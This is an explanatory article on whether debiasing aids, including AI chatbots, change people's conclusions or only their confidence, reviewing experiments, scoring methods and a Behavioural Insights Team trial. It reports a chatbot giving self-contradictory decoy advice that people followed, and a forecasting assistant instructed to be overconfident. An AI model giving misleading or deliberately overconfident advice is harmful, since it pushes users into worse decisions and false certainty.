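# Does AI Help With Reasoning Change People's Conclusions or Only Their Confidence?

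## What debiasing is and how AI systems are used for it

Debiasing is any procedure for reducing a systematic error in judgment. Psychologists have tried warnings, worksheets, classes and computer games. People now also use chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask the chatbot to find the flaw in a plan, question them about their reasons, or argue the other side.

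This kind of help can change a person's conclusion (the answer, choice or side they settle on), their confidence (how likely they think that conclusion is to be right), or both. Many studies measure only one of these, and improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, define a biased judgment as one that departs systematically from an objective standard such as facts, statistics or logic. By this definition, someone who guesses too high as often as too low makes errors but has no bias. Because bias pushes errors in a predictable direction, there is some hope of correcting it.

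### A failing project

Suppose a manager has spent £4 million on a new software system. Finishing it will cost another £2 million and save her company about £1 million. The £4 million is gone whatever she decides, so she should compare only the £2 million with the £1 million, and stop the project. Many people would continue, because stopping would feel like wasting the money already spent. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost bias. Before anyone helps her, the manager believes the project will pay off, which is her prior belief. Her conclusion is to continue, and she is 90% confident in it.

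Now she asks for help. It might persuade her to stop, or it might leave her conclusion unchanged and lower her confidence to 60%. With only two options, she should switch once she thinks continuing is more likely wrong than right. But if her confidence stays above 50%, it can fall a long way and the company still spends the £2 million. Such a fall can still do some good, since a manager who is 60% sure may release the money in stages or ask a colleague to check the figures. A fluent argument might instead persuade her to stop and leave her 99% sure of that decision, and then she will not recheck the savings estimate, even if it was wrong.

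The same thing can happen across many people. If 100 managers each face a decision like this one, 60 might decide correctly while all are 80% confident, which makes the group overconfident by 20 percentage points. One aid changes nobody's decision and lowers everyone's confidence to 60%. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is now perfect, but 40 companies still make the wrong choice. A different aid raises the number of correct decisions to 70 and everyone's confidence to 95%, so the managers are overconfident by 25 points. Statistical scoring rules combine accuracy and confidence into one number, but which aid a company should prefer also depends on what happens after the decision. If the decision is final, the extra correct decisions matter most. If only doubtful managers' decisions are reviewed, the overconfidence may do more harm than the ten extra correct decisions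 do good.

### Listing reasons and considering the opposite

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, started from the known finding that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they called an answer certain. The researchers suspected that people settle on an answer and then attend mainly to the reasons that support it. To test this, they gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each volunteer simply chose an answer and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For ten more, the volunteer first filled in a table with every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was.

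Among this experiment's 68 volunteers with usable data, the share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, and average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Most of that improvement, 4.0 of the 6.3 points, came from the extra correct answers. But only the fall in confidence was statistically significant, and with so few people the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that listing reasons brings confidence closer to accuracy, but only weak evidence that it improves the answers.

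A follow-up with 200 volunteers tested which kind of reason makes the exercise work. Everyone chose an answer first. Some then wrote one reason supporting it, some wrote one reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Only the people who wrote a reason against their answer became better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason didn't help, presumably because people think of those unprompted. This also counts against the idea that the exercise works just by making people try harder, since writing a supporting reason takes effort too.

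The failure of the combined version surprised the researchers. When people wrote one reason on each side, the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one. Similarly, in the ratings from the original experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match) but had no relation to the strength of the reasons against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues advised people who want to judge how much they know to put extra effort into finding contradicting reasons, because other effort would do little.

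Four years later, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) named the general strategy in *Considering the opposite*. They ran two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In each, they led some participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more noticeable. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. The experiments measured judgments about evidence and people, so they bear on conclusions and how people reach them, but they did not measure whether participants' confidence matched their accuracy.

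Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later found the same kind of benefit for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Experts' estimates moved less towards the number when they listed arguments against it, which is again a change in conclusions. Later attempts to reproduce the benefit of considering the opposite have had mixed results, so the technique is promising rather than dependable.

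Asking people whether they have changed their minds is a poor substitute for measuring the change. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and both sides said they had become more extreme. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a later paper on beliefs about violent video games, points out that the experiment recorded only these self-reports and never compared attitudes before and after. People in later experiments also reported becoming more extreme, but when researchers measured attitudes directly, they found no such hardening and, if anything, a slight move towards the middle.

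### Training people to be less biased

Training is meant to make people less biased on questions they have not met yet, whereas listing reasons helps with the question at hand. Morewedge and colleagues tested two forms of training on about 480 people in Pittsburgh, with funding from a research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. In one of the games, the player searches for a missing neighbour. After each level, experts explain the biases at work and the player gets a score for each bias.

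In two experiments, each on a different set of three biases, the researchers scored people's answers for bias before the training, immediately after it, and two or three months later. The games cut bias by 46% and 32% at first, and by 35% and 24% at the later test. The videos cut it by 19% and 26% at first, and most of that effect lasted. These scores measure people's conclusions, and the study reports no confidence ratings. It also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test more than once.

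Straight after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases than people who had played the game. But in the experiment on confirmation bias (the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes) and two other errors, the game players gave much less biased answers. Practice and personal feedback seem to reduce bias more than a good explanation does.

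*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the game about the missing neighbour with 290 students at a business school in Paris. Each student solved a case in an ordinary class, with nothing to connect it to the game. In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to stay in a lucrative race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a sure cost. The story makes racing look attractive, but comparing two graphs, one of races with engine failures and one of races without, shows that failure is almost certain at that day's low temperature. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

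Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, which was the worse option, compared with 58.8% of those who had. The trained students were also less confident in their choices, but this did not explain why they chose better, so the training seems to have affected choices and confidence separately. The study does not settle whether confidence fell mostly among the students who chose wrongly.

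Scheduling, rather than random assignment, determined which students trained before the case, so keener students may have signed up early. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only students who played the training game within three days of the case, before or after, and found a wider gap, 72.7% against 48.0%. Unexpectedly, trained students' written justifications contained fewer arguments for racing but not reliably more against it. This is nearly the reverse of the exercise in which people wrote down contrary reasons, and it suggests that there is more than one way to make reasoning less one-sided.

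More recently, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute session on 71 people who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and on 118 master's students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students before training, and both groups improved by similar amounts. This study also measured biased answers before and after training, with no untrained group for comparison.

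Across the whole field the effects look smaller. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average benefit was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put the typical trained student ahead of roughly 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws in its design. The habit of judging probability by how typical something looks seemed hard to train away, although it shrank a great deal in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues. Swaryandini said in EducationHQ's *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight* that overconfidence was relatively easy to shift. If so, a training programme could look successful because it lowers confidence, while the harder errors stay in people's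 answers.

Researchers know little about whether training lasts or carries over to other tasks. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 adequate studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, and only one of those tested them on a different kind of task. An encouraging exception is *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026), which reports large reductions in some biases that lasted at least 16 months after a college course ended.

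### Kinds of AI aid

A chatbot removes one obstacle to the older methods. Volunteers in the 1980 experiments found it hard to argue against themselves, and 11 of the 66 people asked for a contradicting reason wrote only or mostly supporting ones. A language model can supply contrary reasons in seconds on almost any subject. But the person then reads the reasons instead of searching for them, which may not have the same effect. The 1984 experiments give some grounds for optimism, because materials that brought the opposite to mind helped as much as instructions to think of it.

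People can also use debiasing prompts on AI systems. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked language models that question, a prompt taken from research on human decisions. The models' replies described biases in their own answers and gave counter-arguments.

The aids that researchers have tested fall into six kinds:

- Advice: the AI system recommends an answer, or warns of an error the person may be making.
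- Reflective prompts: the system asks questions that make people examine their own reasoning, without giving them an answer.
- Argument maps: the system draws a diagram of a claim with the reasons for and against it, so that a reader can see what the claim rests on.
- AI debate: two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them.
- Group facilitation: the system guides a discussion among several people, or plays devil's advocate by arguing against the view they are settling on.
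- Persuasive dialogue: the system argues with one person, over several exchanges, for or against something that person believes.

In a trial reported in the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults faced four decisions, one of them about sunk costs. Some had no AI help, some could click for advice, some saw advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI reduced bias, but how well it worked depended on its design and on the type of bias.

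AI alignment researchers try to keep AI systems acting on human values and intentions. They care about debiasing because many of their methods require a person to judge the work of a system that knows more than the person does. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

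## Measuring whether conclusions or confidence changed

To find out what an aid did, researchers need to measure people's answers and their confidence separately, and they need to know what both would have been without the aid. A good test takes five steps:

1. Before seeing the aid, each person gives an answer and says how confident they are in it.
2. The researchers decide at random who gets the aid.
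3. Everyone else spends the same amount of time on the question without it.
4. Everyone gives an answer and a confidence rating again.
5. Days or weeks later, everyone does so once more, with no AI system to help.

### What each step rules out

To measure whether an AI system's advice changes people's conclusions, a study can ask for their answers before and after they see it. If people answer only afterward, someone who changed their mind looks the same as someone who already agreed with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, 20 of which used this two-step process. Asking people how much they trust the system can't replace this process, because someone can trust a system highly without checking whether a particular piece of advice is correct.

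Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. Each person answered alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed confidence. After the explanation, accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. From the confidence ratings alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the explanation helped more than the answer did.

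Asking people for a first answer may commit them to it and make them slower to switch than they would be in ordinary use. If both groups answer first, the comparison between them is still fair, but the aid may seem less effective than it is. Researchers can check this by adding a group that sees the aid without answering first.

Random assignment controls for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a company tests all its managers and gives a debiasing chatbot to the 20 most overconfident. Some are always overconfident, but others had a bad day or an unlucky set of questions. These others will tend to score closer to the average on a second test, so the group will seem to improve even if the chatbot did nothing. The company should instead pick the 40 most overconfident managers and give the chatbot to a random half. Both halves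 will drift towards the average by about the same amount, so any difference between them is evidence about the chatbot's effect. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, people easily mistake this drift for the effect of a programme.

Comparison groups also often change because answering questions about a subject can make people think about it. In trials of brief advice on alcohol, people who get no advice commonly report drinking less by the end. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, examined how much of this was regression to the mean. They followed 967 people in New Zealand for six months and found that those with higher initial scores on a drinking questionnaire tended to show larger falls. Whatever the causes, they will also affect a randomly chosen comparison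 group that answers the same questions.

The comparison group should spend as much time on the question as the chatbot group, because people also think about the question while talking to a chatbot. Koriat and colleagues found that writing down reasons improves calibration without AI, so a comparison group that answers immediately makes the chatbot look better than it is. If the comparison group reads the same facts as plain text, researchers can measure what the conversation adds to the facts. If the group thinks alone or writes down reasons, they can measure whether the chatbot helps more than those methods do. Someone choosing an aid for an organisation should compare it with whatever staff would otherwise do.

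Making the groups spend equal time also reduces unequal dropout. *Developing and testing a web-based intervention to encourage early help-seeking* describes a trial of a website for people with possible lung cancer symptoms, in which the group with the fewest pages to read kept about twice as many participants as the others. Chatbot experiments have the same problem. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, 94% of people without AI help finished, compared with 65% of those whose AI encouraged reflection.

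Unequal dropout can look like a change of mind. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, demonstrated this with an exercise much like a reasoning aid. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked for their position again. Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, reports that 36% of those asked to write an explanation quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group did. This made it seem that explaining one's view increases support for gun control. For example, if 100 people were evenly split and 28 opponents and 8 supporters quit, support would rise from 50% to 66% without anyone changing their mind.

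Recording answers at the start lets researchers see what the people who left had believed. Reips, Overlander and Bannert (2025), in *Dropout analysis*, recommend plotting the share of people remaining at each point of the study, separately for each group. They also recommend collecting background information before the groups see anything different, since even equal dropout rates can mislead if different sorts of people leave each group. *The Law of Attrition* recommends keeping everyone in the analysis and assuming that those who left did not improve. This makes a false finding of improvement less likely, but when many people leave, it can also hide a real improvement. Preventing dropout is better. Zhou and Fishbach halved it by telling people beforehand why finishing mattered and having them write out a promise to answer the open-ended questions.

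The later test without the AI shows whether people kept the change. Someone can copy an AI system's answer without being persuaded by it, then go back to their old view the next day. Asking the same question again will show whether they did. Asking new questions of the same type tests whether the person learned something they can use alone. The two tests can give different results for the same aid, so researchers should say which they used.

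### Scoring answers and confidence together

Once researchers have an answer and a probability for each question, they can calculate a Brier score. They count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract this from the stated probability, and square the result. Someone who was 80% confident scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. The Brier score is the average of these numbers over all the questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. People get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so researchers can base payments on the score without encouraging people to exaggerate or hedge.

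The score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To work them out, researchers group the judgments by stated probability, putting all the 70% judgments together, all the 80% judgments together, and so on.

- Reliability is the squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the share that turned out to be true, averaged over all judgments. It measures calibration error, so despite its name a lower number is better, and 0 is perfect.
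- Resolution is the squared gap between the share that was true in each group and the share that was true overall, averaged in the same way. It measures discrimination, so higher is better.
- Uncertainty is the overall share that was true, multiplied by the share that was not.

Now suppose that everyone states the same confidence in their own answer. There is only one group, so resolution is zero and the score becomes:

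(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The 100 managers in the earlier example began with 60 correct decisions and 80% confidence. The table compares that starting point with four possible results of using an aid.

| Situation | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
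| Only confidence falls | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Only accuracy rises | 70% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Only confidence rises | 60% | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| Both rise | 70% | 95% | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

If confidence stays the same, ten more correct decisions improve the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.22. If confidence also rises to 95%, the score improves only to 0.2725, because the extra overconfidence cancels seven-eighths of the gain. In this second case, the aid changed at least ten decisions and made everyone much more certain, but someone who saw only the Brier scores from before and after would think it had done almost nothing. Researchers should therefore report accuracy and average confidence alongside the score.

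Such a rise in confidence is common. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested eight ways of wording AI advice about whether claims were true. Accuracy reliably improved with five of them, but confidence rose with all eight.

The table leaves out resolution, which matters when people are surer of some answers than of others. A person who gets 60 of 100 answers right and is 60% confident in each scores 0.24. Another person also gets 60 right, but is certain of 20 answers, all correct, and 50% confident in each of the other 80, of which 40 are correct. Both people are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.20 because their resolution is 0.04. Their confidence is also more useful, since a colleague would know which 20 answers to act on and which 80 to check.

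### Counting corrections and new errors

Each aid in the table below raises the number of correct answers among 100 people from 60 to 70, but they do so in very different ways.

| First answer | Final answer | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right (a correction) | 10 | 25 |
| Right | Wrong (a new error) | 0 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Total right at the end | | 70 | 70 |

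Aid B led 15 people to abandon a correct answer, while aid A led nobody to do so. That difference could matter a great deal if each answer is a medical diagnosis. But aid B may be more worth improving, because a version that kept its corrections and avoided its new errors would reach 85.

How many corrections and new errors people make depends partly on how often the AI is right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) therefore uses two rates. One is the share of people who switch to the AI's advice when it would improve their answer. The other is the share who keep their own answer when the AI's advice is worse. If everyone always followed the AI's advice, the first rate would be 100% and the second 0%.

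*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both are needed. The AI was right in 75% of trials. People rejected its advice in 30.5% of all trials, including 20.8% where the advice was correct and 9.7% where it was incorrect. Changing how the AI presented its advice made people follow it more often, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. With one display, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. The second display led to more correct decisions, about 67% against 62%, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same rates of following and rejecting advice would have produced about 56% correct decisions with either display.

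An aid can help people both accept an AI's correct answers and find the right answer when the AI is wrong. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI whose answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers, and when it was wrong they found the right answer 27.5% of the time. Among people who also saw a written explanation from the AI, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 48.5% without the explanation and 72.5% with it, compared with 60% for the AI alone. This result is promising, but each group had only 20 people, and the same kind of explanation gave no such benefit on the visual puzzles.

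Researchers should also look separately at cases where the AI was wrong. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles before and after seeing an AI's label and explanation. When the AI's label was completely wrong, the share of people's labels that matched the reference answers fell from 26% to 18%, but their confidence still rose by about as much as when the AI was right.

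### Belief sliders

Many studies have participants rate a statement on a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) instead of asking separately for an answer and a confidence rating. Experiments on conspiracy theories often use such a slider. Whether the rating is above or below 50 shows the person's conclusion, and its distance from 50 shows their confidence. A 20-point drop changes a person's conclusion if they go from 60 to 40, but only lowers their confidence if they go from 90 to 70.

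Averages make it even harder to tell whether people changed their conclusions. Suppose 100 people start at 80 and their average falls to 64. Everyone may have moved to 64, still believing the statement but a little less firmly. Or 20 people may have dropped to 0 while the other 80 did not move. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to report how many people crossed 50, as well as how far people moved. That count can also mislead, because a slip from 51 to 49 counts as a changed conclusion, so it helps to ask people directly which side they choose. The point at which people should act differently is also not always 50. For example, a doctor may order a test for cancer when the probability is only 10%.

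A slider works well when researchers separate the conclusion from the confidence and there is a correct answer. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. The slider had no starting position, because people might have stayed close to it, and the payment rule rewarded honest answers. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%, and an answer of 20% counted as 80% confidence that the person was under 21. Each participant's overconfidence was their average confidence minus their share of correct answers.

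Some participants saw an AI's estimates for half of the photographs, so the researchers could measure their ability and calibration on the other half. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. Presumably, people who know how good their own judgment is can better tell when to defer to the AI's. Improving someone's calibration may therefore help them use advice better later, even if it changes none of their answers today.

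### An experiment on learning calibration from an AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become better calibrated by seeing an AI's probability estimates. The 300 participants, all beginners, judged from images how likely each white blood cell was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts.

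After studying 40 examples, participants judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, for a possible bonus of $4 that depended on their Brier score. The researchers compared the first stage with the last, leaving out repeated images.

Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three displays. The first showed the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from people's averaged judgments. The second showed probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match the AI's accuracy, so most were below 10% or above 90%. The third showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

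| Display | Calibration error (reliability) | Discrimination (resolution) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| Category only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67.3% → 69.9% |

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell by 0.011 to 0.030 (95% interval), clearly more than in either of the other groups. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Resolution rose most in the cautious group, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

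Overconfidence worsened these beginners' Brier scores. The uncertainty component was 0.25 because half of the cells were blasts, and adding the other components gives the cautious group a starting score of about 0.255. That is no better than answering 50% every time, even though they were classifying 70% of cells correctly. By the end their score was about 0.22, and roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from better calibration. In the researchers' fitted curves, when these participants put the chance of a blast at 90%, the true figure was about two-thirds at first and about three-quarters by the end, so they were still overconfident, but less so.

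They seem to have copied the AI's general caution without learning which cells were hard. Hegeman and colleagues checked this by mathematically correcting each person's probabilities for overall over- or underconfidence. If people had learned to tell hard cells from easy ones, their corrected judgments would have become more informative, with a larger gain in the two groups that saw probabilities. The researchers found no sign of this, but they had not planned the analysis in advance and judged the result from graphs.

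This also explains why the well-calibrated display did not help. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be nearly certain about most cells, but that is too much certainty for people who are right 70% of the time. The beginners were already too certain, so they needed a more cautious example. By the same reasoning, a cautious AI could make an underconfident person's calibration worse, but the experiment did not test this.

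The experiment meets most of the requirements for a fair test. It measured accuracy and confidence before and after, assigned people to groups at random, gave the groups equally long tasks, and removed the AI for the final test. But every group saw the AI, so the small gains in accuracy may come from practice alone. The final test also took place in the same session, so the improvement in calibration might not have lasted. Nobody knows whether it would carry over to other kinds of judgment.

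### Questions with no correct answer

People also use AI systems to think about moral and political questions. Researchers have no answer key for these, so they cannot measure accuracy or calibration, but they can check whether a person's views are consistent, respond to evidence, and stay stable over time.

Researchers test consistency by asking about cases that a person ought to treat alike. The Behavioural Insights Team used two versions of a moral dilemma. In one, someone can save five people from a runaway train by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can save the five only by pushing a man in front of the train. Without AI help, approval of switching the track was about 71 percentage points higher than approval of pushing the man. With an AI that encouraged reflection, the gap was about 56 points, though unequal dropout may explain some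 of the difference. A smaller gap is also not necessarily an improvement. Someone who counts only lives should treat the cases alike, but someone who objects to using a person as a means can reasonably treat them differently. A safer test changes only something that should not matter, such as the wording or the order of the options.

The easiest way to test whether people respond to evidence is to vary the evidence at random. Some people discuss a question with an AI that gives strong evidence, and others with one that gives weak evidence in equally fluent prose. If both groups' views move equally far, the AI's fluency or apparent authority probably caused the change. Researchers can also have the AI present evidence for the opposite side and check whether people's views shift the other way. This method works for moral questions too, because most moral views rest partly on facts, such as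 whether a punishment deters crime.

Stability over time shows whether people held a view in the first place. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) looked at people who said they were 100% certain of false statements about climate change, vaccine side effects or deaths from COVID-19, and found that many of their answers had changed substantially when they were asked again later. If even these answers change this much on their own, some people will appear to change their minds after any conversation with a chatbot. Only a comparison group retested on the same dates can show how many would have changed their answers anyway. Stability also needs to be measured alongside the test of evidence, since a person who ignores every argument will have very stable views.

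## Advice and reflective questions for one person

The simplest AI aid is a chatbot that helps one person with one decision. Its designer must choose whether it gives recommendations or helps users reason for themselves, a distinction drawn in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025). A recommendation can correct a wrong conclusion at once, but people may accept it without thinking. If the chatbot asks questions instead, people have to do the thinking themselves and may reach the same wrong conclusion again.

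A few lines of text are enough to switch a chatbot between giving advice and asking reflective questions. In its trial, the Behavioural Insights Team used the same model for both, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it the full text of each question people were facing. The team told the advice version that it was free to help in full, "including giving your best guess". It told the reflective version to help people reach their own conclusions by focusing on "how to think, not what to think", and suggested open-ended questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" The reflective version could also explain common decision-making traps, so a user might learn about the sunk-cost bias without hearing which option to pick.

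### What the Behavioural Insights Team found

The team randomly assigned people to get no AI help, advice on request, a chatbot that gave advice, or a chatbot that asked reflective questions. People in the last two groups had to message their chatbot at least once before answering.

To measure each bias, the team wrote two versions of a scenario that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision. In the sunk-cost scenario, the organiser of a club meeting has booked a hotel room, and then a library offers a better room free. Half the participants read that they had already paid the full $300 for the hotel, and the other half read that they had paid a $30 deposit and would owe the rest. The library is the better choice in both versions, but without AI help, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those told they had paid in full.

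The other scenarios worked in a similar way:

- Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver takes the route to the airport that makes drivers late 11% of the time, instead of one that makes them late 15% of the time. The passenger either catches the flight or misses it, and the driver then chooses a route for the next trip.
- For anchoring, people said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000. Then they estimated it.
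- The decoy effect is a change in people's choices when a seller adds an option that is clearly worse than another. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online one for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125.

The table gives the size of each effect, based on the team's statistical estimates. The last row shows the gap in approval between diverting the runaway train and pushing the man.

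| Effect | No AI | Advice on request | Advice shown | Reflective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (shift in the median estimate) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy (percentage points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Trolley problem (percentage points) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56 |

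Showing people advice greatly reduced three of the biases and increased the decoy effect, and all four changes were statistically significant. The reflective chatbot's only significant effect was on the trolley problem, where people's answers to the two cases became more alike.

The advice changed people's conclusions. Among people who had paid the hotel in full, the share who kept the booking fell from about 52% to 32%. After a missed flight, the share who switched to the worse route fell from about 65% to 31%. The effect on confidence is unknown because the team never asked people how sure they were of their answers. It asked how satisfied they were with the chatbot and how they thought other people would judge the trolley cases, but neither measures confidence in one's own answer.

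The sunk-cost result for the reflective chatbot also shows that a smaller bias doesn't always mean better decisions. With the chatbot, the gap between people who had paid in full and people who had paid only the deposit shrank from 29 points to 24. About 53% of those who had paid in full still kept the hotel, almost the same as without AI. The two groups' choices became more alike because more people in the deposit group made the worse choice, about 30% instead of 23%.

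Dropout makes all these results less certain. The reflective group lost many people, and 30% of the group that saw advice also dropped out. In a worst-case calculation, the team assumed that the missing people would have given the answers least favorable to the findings, and some effects could then shrink a lot or reverse. The people who left did differ from those who stayed in age, employment and income. The published group sizes also contain a small error. The team gives 1,081 as the final number in the advice-on-request group, but only 1,072 people finished, and the overall total implies the number should be 1,018.

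### Better reasoning or copied answers

People who understand why the $300 no longer matters will choose the library, but so will people who copy the chatbot's answer. The trial was not designed to tell these two groups apart, but several of its results suggest that copying explains much of the improvement.

The two groups that had to use a chatbot spent almost the same time on the survey, a median of 9 minutes 49 seconds with advice and 9 minutes 48 seconds with reflective questions. They used the same model and had to interact with it in the same way. If slowing down and thinking were enough to reduce these biases, the reflective group should have improved about as much as the advice group. It mostly didn't, so the advice group probably improved because of the recommendations.

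In the anchoring task, the model could supply the answer. About 9,900 babies are born in the US each day. Among people who had seen the low number, the median estimate was about 600 without AI and about 8,800 with its advice. Their estimates were much better with advice, but people can learn a fact without learning to resist an anchor.

The decoy result is the most revealing because the advice was poor. When people saw only two subscriptions, the chatbot sometimes warned that the expensive one was there to make the other look cheap, which pushed people towards the cheap one. When the decoy was present, the chatbot sometimes explained correctly that it would push people towards the expensive bundle, then recommended the bundle anyway. People's choices moved in the same direction as the advice. Among people shown the advice, about 85% chose the cheap subscription without the decoy and 55% with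 it, compared with 78% and 68% among people who had no AI. People who had understood the chatbot's explanation of decoys should have been harder to influence with a decoy.

At the end, the team gave everyone two new problems to solve without the chatbots, one with a decoy among gym memberships and one about a non-refundable ticket for a film with terrible reviews. People who had used AI showed about as much bias as people who had not. The gym result means little, since the earlier advice about decoys was incoherent. The film result matters more, because the earlier advice about the hotel was good and had worked. Still, one short conversation is little training. The games that produced lasting improvement gave people about an hour of practice with feedback.

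If an organisation's staff will always have the chatbot, copying good advice may be acceptable. If staff will sometimes have to decide alone, this trial gives no reason to expect them to do better. Either way, the organisation should check the advice separately for each kind of decision, since the same model helped with three biases and worsened a fourth.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

An earlier experiment raised a similar doubt about why AI advice helps. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast six numbers, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate at the end of the year. Everyone had a chatbot to consult, but the chatbots differed:

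- One group used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to act as a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It was to start from how often similar things had happened, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range of uncertainty.
- Another group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened.
- The comparison group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts.

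Compared with the weaker model, the careful assistant reduced people's average error by 24% and the overconfident one reduced it by 28%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when researchers asked the assistants themselves for forecasts, the overconfident one did worse on all six questions. It overestimated the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, while the careful one overestimated it by 20%. If the assistants had helped mainly by correcting biased reasoning, one designed to be biased should not have helped so much.

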